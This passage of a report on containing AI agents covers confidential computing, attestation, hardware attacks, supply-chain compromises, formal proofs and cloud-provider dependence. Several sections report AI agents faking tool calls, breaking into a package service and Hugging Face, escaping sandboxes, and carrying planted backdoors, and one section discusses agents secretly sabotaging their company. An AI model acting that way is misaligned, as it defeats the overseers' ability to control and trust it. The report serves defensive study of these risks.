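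| Left out | Physical attacks, side channels, denial of service | The filter's own mistakes, attacks on the filter | Physical attacks, denial of service, misuse of approved services |
| Measured cost | 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines, 36% slower than containers | 25–38% more latency | 7% longer per task, 51–70% less socket throughput |
| Missing from the tests | Isolation by privilege level, trusted boot | Models inside the protected area | Commercial hardware with the required features |

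### Omega and the hostile cloud operator

Omega is designed for an adversary who controls the hypervisor, host operating system, network, storage and scheduler. Confidential virtual machines take about 18 seconds to start and a host can run only about 500 of them, so Omega puts many agents in one and uses the processor's privilege levels to separate the agents from the trusted software. A monitor has the highest privilege, the runtime that manages the agents comes next, and the agents have the lowest. The agents have no direct network access, and every request to a tool or another agent goes through a policy engine that they can't modify.

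After each task, the user can receive a report that combines measurements of the platform, the GPU, the model, the agent's code, the policy, the input and the result. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. Omega can store and reuse these measurements, so later tasks add only about 0.2 seconds for the input and output. The slowdowns in the table exclude measurement time.

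Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to show that, if a user accepts the final report, a genuine copy of Omega produced the result. The proof assumes that AMD's and Nvidia's attestation works. The proof is a strong result about the protocol, but it doesn't show that the underlying software is free of flaws. Much of that software is large by Anderson's standard, because the trusted runtime uses Linux and the part that enforces policy is written mainly in Python.

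The prototype lacks the privilege levels that would separate the agent from the policy engine in their shared virtual machine, which matters a good deal for AI control. The team timed switches between levels separately and estimated that they would slow agents by no more than 0.03%. That estimate may well be right, but nobody has tested whether the isolation would keep a hostile agent away from the policy engine.

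Omega lists model attestation as its defence against backdoors from a model provider. Attestation would reveal that somebody had substituted a different model, but it would not detect a backdoor already in the approved model, because the measurement would still match.

### Proving that a filter ran

Jin and colleagues consider a user who talks to somebody else's agent online and can't tell whether its advertised safety filter is running. The developer puts an open-source program containing the filter into a TEE. The developer loads the private agent only after the hardware or platform has measured this program, so the agent's design stays secret. For each reply, the TEE signs a statement containing the program's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply. Users can compute the expected measurement themselves because the program is open source.

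Creating a statement took about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took five. The team altered the filter's code, the statement or the reply in 210 trials, and the check detected every change. The machine cost $0.192 an hour to rent, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, because the protected area needs much more memory.

The prototype uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, in which Amazon's hypervisor measures the code and protects the keys, so the cloud operator remains in the trusted computing base. Trusting Amazon is reasonable when the adversary is a dishonest developer who rents from it, but the design would not protect against the adversary Omega assumes.

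The statement proves only that the protected program requested a safety verdict and followed its rules when it got one. The agent's model and the safety model, Llama Guard 3, both ran on outside services that the program called over the internet. The program can check that it has reached the right service, but the attestation doesn't cover what the service runs.

The filter's verdicts were often wrong. On a set of toxic conversations, Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe cases, and 41% of the cases it flagged were safe. If users saw a valid proof with every reply, the missed cases would come with one too. Since the filter is public, a malicious developer can also test against it until something gets through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

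Another limit is that the developer's agent is loaded after measurement and runs inside the same protected area as the filter. If the agent can execute commands there, it may be able to bypass the filter. The suggested remedy is to let developers supply only prompts, but this rules out many useful agents.

### Airlock and the hostile agent

Airlock avoids this problem by giving the agent and its supervisor separate confidential virtual machines. Even if the agent fully controls its own kernel, it can reach files and the network only through the supervisor's machine. Modified firmware enforces this by preventing the agent's machine from sharing memory with anything else. The supervisor checks each request against the user's policy. It also keeps the real credentials and gives the agent placeholders.

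If the supervisor's machine stops, the agent loses access to its files and the network, so an operator can stop the agent from acting on the outside world by switching off the supervisor.

The supervisor also records the agent's file operations and connections in an append-only ledger that Microsoft operates. Each new encrypted web connection must wait about a quarter of a second for the ledger to record it. An attacker who later took over the supervisor could falsify new entries but not change old ones. The attacker could hide at most a few seconds of activity that had not yet reached the ledger, and that activity could not include new encrypted web connections.

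Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft measured the slowdown on 12 kinds of task. The average task time rose from 85.7 seconds to 91.4, or to 95.0 with the ledger. The large fall in socket throughput had little effect because the agents spent most of their time waiting for a model. It would matter more for agents that move a lot of data.

Airlock's speed figures are approximate because no processor with the Arm features it needs was on sale when the team built it, so they used a development board that imitated those features in software. The experiments measured only speed, so the case for Airlock's security rests mainly on reasoning about its design. The supervisor's machine runs its own Linux kernel and handles requests from a hostile agent, so a flaw in that handling could still let the agent in.

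Airlock would have helped with some of what went wrong at OpenAI. An agent couldn't have faked a file operation or a connection in the supervisor's records, as some agents faked tool calls in July. It might still have faked the result of a calculation, because the supervisor doesn't monitor everything the agent computes. Airlock also wouldn't have blocked the route through the package service, because the service was an approved destination and Airlock's guarantees don't cover the misuse of approved services.

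### Attacks on the hardware

Omega and Airlock both exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but these attacks became much cheaper in 2025. In an attack called Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used a device they built for less than 50 euros to extract sensitive information from protected servers. The attack also got past a memory check that AMD had introduced after an earlier attack.

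In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that works on servers with newer memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), they used equipment that cost under $1,000 to extract keys from both Intel's and AMD's protections, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines. With stolen attestation keys, they could also run AI workloads without protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check.

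The theft of an attestation key is worse than the theft of one virtual machine's data, because whoever has the key can sign a report about code that never ran, and the verifier will accept the signature. The attacker needs physical access to only one suitable machine, perhaps their own. This undermines the use of attestation to check a distant provider, unless the verifier also knows whose machine signed the report.

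Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations. The chipmakers can fairly say they never promised to resist these attacks, but many customers want confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the cloud operator, who has the easiest physical access.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a complete fix requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor. Until new chips include those changes, it proposes verifying which organisation manages the machine. This is sensible, because an attacker who can't get near a machine can't attach anything to it. It also means the customer must again trust the cloud company's guards, locks and technicians.

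A software agent can't plug in a device, so attacks that need no physical access are more relevant to containment. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) carried out such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. With control of a server's software and firmware, they recovered the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. They could then forge a valid attestation report for any firmware version, including versions in which AMD had fixed known flaws.

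AMD published a security notice about one part of the attack and said the other part needed no action, because an attacker would first have to exploit a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. That is not very reassuring, since Shen and Qin completed the whole attack on real processors and nobody can rewrite the code built into chips already in use. Verifiers can protect themselves by refusing reports from Milan processors, because AMD issues separate certificates for each processor family. The result covers only Milan, so newer generations may not have the same weakness.

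An agent would need to control the host and its firmware before it could try this. Taking over a host is realistic, since OpenAI's agents did so in July, but changing firmware is a further step. An organisation that relies on attestation to contain agents should therefore restrict who can change firmware as carefully as it protects its credentials.

### Whether the signatures will last

Attestation also relies on the security of its signature algorithm. AMD signs its reports with ECDSA on the P-384 curve, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge such signatures. US officials gave another reason for concern in December 2026, when they said AI companies had told them of discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most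 sensitive government systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster transition (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

The officials' statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so it isn't publicly known whether they include attestation signatures. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they also advised businesses to move quickly. The advice matters for attestation even if the new discoveries don't affect ECDSA, because the NSA's current standard for sensitive systems replaces ECDSA with quantum-resistant signatures.

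Signatures are less urgent than encryption in one respect. Adversaries can collect encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption, but a signature forged in ten years can't make a verifier release a key today. Old reports kept as evidence, like those in Airlock's ledger, are a partial exception, because if attackers can forge the signatures, auditors will need independent proof of when each report was made.

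Hardware is slow to replace. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reported the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A website can change its signature algorithm with a software update, but an attestation key starts from secrets fixed in the chip, and changing its algorithm would mean changing the chip's firmware, the maker's certificates and every verifier together. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to switch algorithms as the real measure of readiness. For attestation, that ability depends mostly on the chip maker, so an organisation buying servers to run its safeguards for several years should first find out whether the maker can update those servers.

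## Open source, reproducible builds and machine-checked proofs

Attestation identifies the program that a machine started but doesn't show what that program does. To find out, an outsider, such as a customer whose agents run on a provider's platform, needs a chain of evidence connecting human-readable source code to the code on the machine.

### From readable source to running code

Suppose a provider runs the proxy that keeps a customer's agents off the internet. The customer could check it as follows:

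1. The provider publishes the source code, and people other than its authors review it.
2. Somebody independent builds the program from that source and gets exactly the same bytes as the provider.
3. The provider signs the program, so anyone can check who released it and that nobody has altered it since.
4. The provider enters the program's hash in a public append-only log, where it can add entries but can't change old ones unnoticed.
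5. The machine attests to the hash of the program it started, and the customer's software looks for that hash in the log before relying on the machine.

Each missing link leaves a different gap.

| Missing link | What an outsider can still conclude | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The running program comes from the published source | The source contains a flaw or a hidden function |
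| Repeatable build | The provider released this program and is running it | Somebody changed the program while building it |
| Signature | The running program comes from the published source | An intruder released it in the provider's name |
| Public log | The provider signed the program on this machine | Reviewers and other customers saw a different version |
| Attestation | The provider released a program that reviewers have examined | The machine is running something else |

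A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source in the same environment gets the same program, bit for bit. If a build isn't reproducible, as *Lila* (2026) explains, users have to assume that the published program matches its source. Builds often vary for innocent reasons. A tool may record the time, list files in a different order or fetch whichever version of a library is newest that day.

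Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, decided in May 2026 that it must ship reproducible packages. Its software now holds back new packages that others can't reproduce and existing ones that have stopped being reproducible (Debian, *bits from the release team*, 2026).

Containers, which much open-source agent software relies on, are far behind on reproducibility. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tried to build container images from 2,000 GitHub projects that included a recipe for one. Only 1,123 produced an image. Solarin built each of these twice on the same system, and the two images matched for 30 projects, or 2.7%. Better settings for the build tools made the images match for another 209, but 884 still differed.

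Solarin also rebuilt an official image for the Go programming language and found that two of its five layers differed from the published ones, apparently because of timestamps and other metadata. Such differences are harmless in themselves, but if nearly every rebuild differs from the original, a mismatch is no longer a warning sign, and a malicious change can go unnoticed among the harmless ones.

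*Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the share of reproducible apps in F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, has risen. However, the study tried to rebuild 18,904 past versions that had once been reproducible, and found that rebuilding gets harder as tools change. An investigator who rebuilds a monitor a year after an incident may therefore get a mismatch that has nothing to do with tampering.

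*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that reproducibility benefits users only if independent verifiers rebuild the software and package managers act on the results, and that very few such verifiers exist. An organisation that depends on an open-source sandbox or proxy could rebuild and check those few programs itself, which would take much less work than rebuilding everything it runs.

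### The xz backdoor

In 2024 an attacker got past almost the whole chain through xz, a compression tool whose library several Linux distributions load into the program that handles remote logins. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) describes how somebody using the name Jia Tan made useful contributions to xz over about three years and became a trusted maintainer. Jia Tan then released two versions with a hidden change that would have let an attacker run commands on affected machines.

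People who reviewed the public code had little chance of finding the backdoor. Most of the malicious code was there in disguise, but the part that activated it was only in the release archive, the packaged source that maintainers prepare for distributions. The other links wouldn't have helped. Jia Tan had signed the archive, so the signature was valid. Xz builds reproducibly, so anyone who built from that archive would have got the same corrupted program. With a log, everyone would have seen the same bad release, and attestation would have confirmed that it was running.

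Freund, a database developer rather than a security researcher, found the backdoor by luck while investigating why remote logins were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). At that point, the bad releases had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions.

Malka, who helps develop one of the distributions that shipped the bad version, proposes a check that could have caught it. Like Wheeler's compiler test, it compares two builds of the same program, in this case xz built from the archive and xz built from the public repository. Comparing the source files directly would raise too many false alarms, because maintainers routinely add things like manuals to the archive. Harmless additions like these should not change the built program, so a mismatch between the two builds would suggest tampering.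 An attacker could defeat the check by putting the whole backdoor in the repository, but reviewers would then have a chance to see it.

### The LiteLLM compromise

In 2026 attackers corrupted LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that many organisations place between their agents and their models. The gateway passes requests to hundreds of language models. It can also hold an organisation's model credentials and record or check what its agents send, so it often belongs to the trusted computing base.

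On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers bypassed the project's normal release process and didn't touch its source repository, so reading the source would not have revealed the malicious code. That code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys from machines that installed it. Such keys could give an attacker control of the platform beneath an agent as well as the gateway.

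LiteLLM suspects that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its code. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, made the same connection on a public mailing list that day. If this is right, a tool that LiteLLM had added for safety became a trusted component, because compromising it was enough to expose the project's publishing credentials.

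Luck again played a part in the discovery. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) reports that people noticed the attack because a mistake in the malware crashed their machines. Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes but warns anyone who installed the package within a window of more than five hours, while NHS Digital (2026) records that PyPI quarantined the packages after three hours. LiteLLM has about 3.4 million downloads a day, according to a figure from the security company Snyk cited in heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* (2026). At a steady rate, that would be about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours, though not all would have been of the bad versions.

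LiteLLM's official container image avoided the corrupted release because it specifies exact package versions and so never fetched the new ones. This practice also keeps out security fixes, and Dinaburg's agent escaped through a library that lacked fixes the library's developers had already made. A reasonable compromise is to wait a few days before adopting ordinary updates but install urgent fixes at once.

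LiteLLM has since rebuilt its release process and begun signing its container images. Signed images alone would not have stopped this attack, because the attackers replaced the Python packages.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has implemented most of the chain in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which runs models too large for its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2024, describes servers that can run only code Apple has signed and can't load more code while operating. They have no remote shell, so administrators can't log in and change them, even during an outage.

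Apple records the measurement of every release in an append-only log and also publishes the software. Before a phone sends a request, it checks that the server's attested measurement matches a logged release, then encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed this check can read it. If Apple built a special version to copy one person's data, that person's phone would not send requests to it unless Apple had also logged that version publicly.

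The chain still has gaps. Apple publishes only part of the source code, so researchers mostly have to study compiled programs that they can't rebuild from source. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software after logging a release, so phones may send data to a release that no outsider has examined. The log makes misconduct discoverable but doesn't prevent it. The risk of discovery is a strong deterrent for a company with a reputation to protect, but a weaker one for an intruder who needs only a few weeks.

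In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* counts everything from the firmware to the application as part of the trusted computing base. This includes the host's operating system, which Apple does not rely on confidential computing to exclude. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google and Apple built an open-source host stack for this, so outsiders can inspect that layer too.

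Apple has also taken steps against hardware failures that could undermine attestation. For components that could leak users' data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so stealing one chip maker's key should not be enough to forge it. A ledger lists all the hardware in the fleet, which could help expose a forged report from a machine outside the fleet, the danger TEE.fail revealed. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

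Google's service, Private AI Compute, also has a log, which NCC Group (2025) audited along with other components. An audit describes a system at the time of the audit, whereas anyone can inspect each new release of published software.

Apple designed PCC to protect users' data, not to contain agents. Like attestation in general, its design suits safeguards such as a monitor or log writer better than it suits an agent's workspace. However, attackers can test against a published monitor, as they can against Jin and colleagues' public filter.

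### What the seL4 proofs cover

Reproducible builds, signatures, logs and attestation establish which code is running, but not whether it is safe. That judgment is left to reviewers, who can miss a lot. For small programs, a machine-checked proof can do better. Programmers write a formal specification of what the program should do and prove that the code meets it for every possible input. Another program, the proof checker, then verifies each step.

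The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel whose developers completed its main proof in 2009. A microkernel provides only the most basic functions and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary processes. seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code (Heiser, *seL4*, 2026). The original proof covered 8,500 lines of C, took 11 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design and new tools. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines.

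Heiser says proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If this holds exactly, a kernel whose specification is a thousand times larger would need a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years. Proving the kernel one module at a time would reduce this, but because effort grows so quickly with size, Anderson's requirement that the reference monitor be small matters even more for proof than for inspection.

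The main proof shows that the C code does what the specification requires, which rules out many common flaws, such as writing outside the intended area of memory. Further proofs show that the kernel can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. Separate tools check that the compiled program matches the C code, so they would catch a corrupt compiler like Thompson's. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this check for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors, neither of which is common in cloud servers.

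seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what the proofs take for granted:

- The hardware works correctly, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of assembly code (for Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't misbehave.
- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs, an assumption the developers consider far less likely to fail than those about hardware.

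The confidentiality proof also doesn't cover timing channels, so it doesn't rule out the covert channels that Lampson described. As of March 2026, the proofs covered only one processor core, but a server that runs many agents has dozens.

Heiser writes that the proofs take the kernel out of the trusted computing base. If the base includes everything whose failure could break a policy, the kernel is still in it, because faulty hardware could make it fail. But the proofs give very good reason to believe the kernel will work, which makes it trustworthy as well as trusted.

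A kernel like this could help prevent escapes like those Dinaburg saw, which went through the device model and its libraries. On seL4, the software that supports each virtual machine runs as a separate, isolated process, so an agent that took it over would still have to get past the kernel to reach another virtual machine.

The main obstacle is that seL4 leaves out services that a useful system needs. Building such a system on it has required rare expertise, and Heiser's examples of its use are electric cars, aircraft and other specialised equipment, not cloud servers. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, supplies the missing services as small, separate modules. One of its network drivers has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775. Heiser expects the LionsOS proofs to be finished in 2027.

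People wrote the seL4 proofs mostly by hand, but Heiser reports early signs that automated tools can verify modules as small as those in LionsOS. Language models could reduce the labor further, and they need not be trusted, because a sound checker rejects an invalid proof even if a hostile model wrote it. A model could still do harm by writing a weak specification, since a proof that a program meets it would be worth little. People would therefore have to read the specification and the assumptions, but not the proof.

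Proofs also find mistakes in code that has already been tested extensively. In May 2026 Apple published proofs for its implementations of two quantum-resistant cryptographic algorithms. The proofs took more than 50,000 steps, according to AppleInsider's *How Apple turned to math to defend against next-gen attacks on encryption*. 9to5Mac reports that the work revealed a missing step in the code that could have silently corrupted results without being detected by any existing test. Apple also found an error in a third party's proof.

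### Cedar and the limits of a proven policy engine

Programmers have also applied proofs to policy engines. Cedar is an open-source language for access rules, developed by Amazon's cloud company, AWS. Its programmers first write a simple model of Cedar's engine in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and prove that the model has the properties they want. They then write the working engine in Rust, an ordinary programming language, and run it and the model on millions of random inputs to check that they agree. According to Lean's website, the models are about a tenth the size of the working code.

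The proofs therefore apply to the model, and only tests connect the model to the engine that makes the decisions. Shah (2024) reported in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* that tests using an earlier version of the model had found 25 bugs, while failed attempts at proof had found four. Random tests may still miss a flaw that only a very unusual request would trigger, and a hostile agent might look for such a request.

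AWS relied less on a separate model for the engine that controls access to its cloud services. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how programmers wrote a new engine in a language that supports proofs and generated Java code from it. They also compared the new engine's behaviour with 10¹⁵ samples from the live service before deployment. This approach still requires trust in the program that generates the Java.

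Even a perfect engine will apply a mistaken rule, such as the mistyped £500 refund limit in the earlier example. Automated analysis can catch some of these mistakes. *SymCert* describes tools that can check that a Cedar policy never grants unintended access, or that two sets of rules are equivalent. Analysis could expose the £500 rule if somebody had separately specified that no refund may exceed £50. It can't supply a limit that nobody thought of, or detect whether an agent has altered the records that the engine reads.

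### Model weights

As with Omega's model attestation, a matching hash shows only that a model's weights haven't changed since the developer released them, not that they are free of planted behaviour.

*AI Integrity*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve an attacker. A subverted model may behave normally until it encounters a trigger phrase. In a more advanced attack, it might work towards the attacker's goals in many situations without a trigger.

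IAPS reports that in 2025 a single security researcher planted a backdoor in DeepSeek's R1 model by placing text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. The text later allowed users to bypass the model's safeguards. Checking a hash of the released weights would not have revealed the backdoor, because the text had influenced the weights before DeepSeek released them.

Reproducible training wouldn't solve the problem either. Even if a developer could repeat a training run bit for bit, the same poisoned data would produce the same backdoor, just as the corrupted xz archive produced the same corrupted program every time. IAPS therefore recommends securing the systems used for training, auditing the data and keeping records of where it came from, and examining the finished model's behaviour and internal workings. It also recommends AI control, because it may never be possible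 to be certain that a model is sound.

Control measures often rely on a model too. If the agent and its monitor use the same weights, one planted trigger could make the agent misbehave and the monitor ignore the misbehavior.

### When agents write the platform

Jia Tan was a trusted contributor to software that other people's security depended on. An AI company that lets agents write its platform has many contributors whose intentions it can't verify, and their code may include the software that confines them.

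In Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?*, Buck Shlegeris imagines a company where huge numbers of agents do AI research while secretly working against the company. In the better case, the agents only use the company's computers, submitting jobs to a scheduler that runs each one within fixed permissions, much as it would for a human researcher. In the worse case, the agents also rewrite the scheduler, the operating system's kernel and the network code, which gives them many more places to hide a deliberate flaw.

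Shlegeris gives several reasons why a company might accept the worse case. New hardware needs new low-level code, and customers can now program some network equipment. Rewriting old code might also make expensive machines run faster. A company might also replace standard software because it fears that attackers have found or planted flaws in it. The xz and LiteLLM cases show that this fear is reasonable, but if agents write the replacement, the company still depends on code from an untrusted author.

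A company might also weaken isolation without rewriting anything. People work in separate containers partly to avoid disrupting one another, and they accept some wasted computing power in return. In Shlegeris's scenario, there are so many fast AI workers that each has very roughly a thousandth of the computing power available to a human programmer in 2025. The company would then have a strong incentive to put many agents on one server, where tracking what they pass to one another would be much harder.

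A company may lose little by keeping agents as users. Shlegeris guesses that most improvements in training efficiency will come from code that security doesn't depend on, such as new model designs. Agents can also easily handle detailed permissions that would frustrate people, so a company could make its rules stricter. But Shlegeris is unsure what companies will do, and found that most of the infrastructure engineers consulted had not thought through how this future would work.

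Restricting agents to the role of users removes only some of the danger. OpenAI's agents started as users when they attacked its package service and cluster in July, and gained administrator rights. Shlegeris also points out that agents with a researcher's normal permissions might run unauthorised copies of a model or poison the next model's training data without breaking any rule the platform enforces.

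The share of a company's code that AI writes is a poor measure of this risk, because an agent could write thousands of lines of analysis scripts without affecting containment, or remove a safeguard with a one-line change to the scheduler. Companies could more usefully disclose which parts of the trusted computing base agents can change and who has to approve those changes.

Reproducible builds, signatures and logs offer little protection against a hostile author, who can put a flaw in the source. Proofs are more promising, since a checker will reject code that breaks its specification however well the author has hidden the flaw. But the seL4 proofs don't yet cover multiple cores or timing channels, both of which matter for a scheduler that runs many agents on one machine. Until proofs cover that kind of scheduler code, a company that lets agents write it has to rely on people or other models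 to spot deliberate flaws.

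## Dependence on providers, and what self-hosting changes

Most organisations that run agents rent the platform beneath them, often from one of three companies. Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon Web Services (AWS) received 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). No other company had more than 4%. The three companies' combined share was slightly higher a year earlier, at 63% according to TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*, but the market has since grown by 55%.

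These shares show which companies customers pay, which can differ from the companies whose machines do the work. Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten for the first time with 2% of the market, yet it depends heavily on other companies' machines. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, according to its amended prospectus, Anthropic has committed to paying Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. A customer that buys a hosted agent from Anthropic to avoid the three largest cloud companies therefore probably still relies on at least one of them.

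### Suppliers that are also investors

The cloud companies also own parts of the AI developers they supply. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, and Google has an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic goes public, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon also invested $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, two months before its April deal with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*.

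These investments don't give the cloud companies control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its "strategic business partners" mainly hold non-voting shares, and that a trust with no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the directors. Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12% (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The cloud companies have more influence as suppliers and sellers. Sales through their online marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

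This matters to a customer who hopes that one company will act as a check on another. If an agent uses Anthropic's Claude inside Amazon's sandbox, Amazon is well placed to notice the model misbehaving, but it also profits from selling Claude and owns part of Anthropic. Amazon would still have good reason to protect its own machines, but less reason to tell the public if it found Claude hard to contain.

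### The model and its safeguards from one supplier

AWS sells Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a group of services for running agents. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describe microVMs to run the agents in, an identity service, a gateway for their requests and tools for evaluating their work. A policy engine became generally available in March 2026. When an agent requests a tool, the gateway intercepts the request and the engine checks it against the customer's rules, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Since June, the same check can include Amazon's content filters, and AgentCore's logging service records the result, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). In most regions, the default model is Claude Opus 5.

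One supplier can thus provide the model, the sandbox, the policy engine, the filters, the identity system and the logs. This has advantages. The policy check runs outside the agent's code, so the agent can't skip it for requests that go through the gateway. The rules are written in Cedar, which AWS has tested unusually thoroughly. A small company that bought the same parts from six suppliers would have to connect them itself and would probably make mistakes.

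The disadvantage is that someone with enough control of the customer's AWS account could loosen the rules, turn off the filters and interfere with the logs. In November 2026 AWS partly remedied this by letting an organisation set limits on AgentCore centrally for all its accounts. An intruder who takes over one account can't lift those limits, although one who takes over the top-level account presumably can.

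The supplier can also change trusted parts without asking the customer. AWS warns in the release notes that "Managed defaults can evolve", so an agent that a customer tested with one model may later run on another. AWS advises customers who need fixed behaviour to name the model and each tool explicitly. In another entry from November, AWS reports that it changed a policy it manages so that three permissions for obtaining agents' access tokens now cover all resources. AWS may have had a good reason, but the change altered part of the identity system beneath customers' agents. A customer who missed the announcement would have an outdated picture of its own trusted computing base.

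AgentCore also lets customers write rules in ordinary language, which it converts to Cedar automatically, so somebody should check the converted rules.

Model developers offer similar packages. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Managed Agents, which supplied the model, the scaffold and the sandbox together. The Decoder reported that the service ran only on Anthropic's infrastructure at launch.

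### When a provider is breached

A provider can fail its customers because an intruder breaks in, because its service stops working, because a government compels it to act, or because it puts its own interests first. A remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another, or make it worse. A spare provider helps when the first goes offline, but it also gives an intruder a second place to find the same data.

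Many organisations were relying on Hugging Face to store their models and data when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. On 16 July the company said it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and that it had checked the software it publishes and found it clean. It was still working out whether the intruders had reached customers' data. It recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Customers could do little more, because only Hugging Face could examine its servers.

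Far larger providers have also been breached. In 2023, intruders whom investigators linked to China used a Microsoft signing key to forge credentials and read the email of senior US officials. The State Department discovered the intrusion from detailed logs that it had paid extra for. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable. One key gave access to accounts at many organisations, much as the stolen key to OpenAI's package service later gave agents administrator access. The State Department's discovery is also a good reason for customers to keep and read their own records, even when the provider has far more security staff.

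### When a provider's service fails

On 19 October 2025, services in AWS's Northern Virginia region, its most popular, began to fail. InfoQ (2025) traces the outage to a hidden defect in the automated system that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Customers also had trouble starting new virtual machines and running code on demand.

The knock-on effects lasted much longer than the original fault. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the database had raised error rates for just under three hours. Later that day, some load balancers had connection errors for more than eight hours, and the whole event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

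The effect of such an outage on an agent depends on which parts stop. If the agent and its safeguards all run in the affected region, the agent probably stops too, which is inconvenient but safe. The outage is dangerous when the agent keeps running elsewhere while its monitor or log store is down. An operator has to decide beforehand whether the agent should then stop or continue unsupervised. Lampson and colleagues' "fail-secure" design would stop it, but a company that loses money while its agents are idle will be tempted to keep them running.

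An outage can also disable the means of responding to it. According to Akamai, some companies' written procedures for switching to backup systems relied on sending commands to AWS, which wasn't possible during the outage. A plan for stopping an agent through the provider's control panel would have the same weakness. Akamai also found that spreading a system across several of AWS's data centres in the region offered no protection when the underlying service failed. Akamai competes with AWS, but InfoQ's account of how many services depended on one database supports the point.

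### When a government compels a provider

Governments can legally order a provider to hand over data it holds. In 2013 US prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft challenged it. In 2018, before the Supreme Court decided the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control wherever they keep it. The Court then dismissed *United States v. Microsoft* because the new law had settled the dispute.

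For a company that runs agents, the data could include complete transcripts, the files the agents read and the rules that restrain them. A customer outside the US can't avoid such an order just by choosing a European data centre run by an American company. Confidential computing helps if it keeps the data from the operator, although a government might then try to compel the operator to change its software.

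Self-hosted data is still subject to legal orders, but the authorities usually have to approach the owner, who then knows about the order and can contest it. If a provider holds the data instead, it may be forbidden to tell its customer about the order.

### When a provider's interests differ

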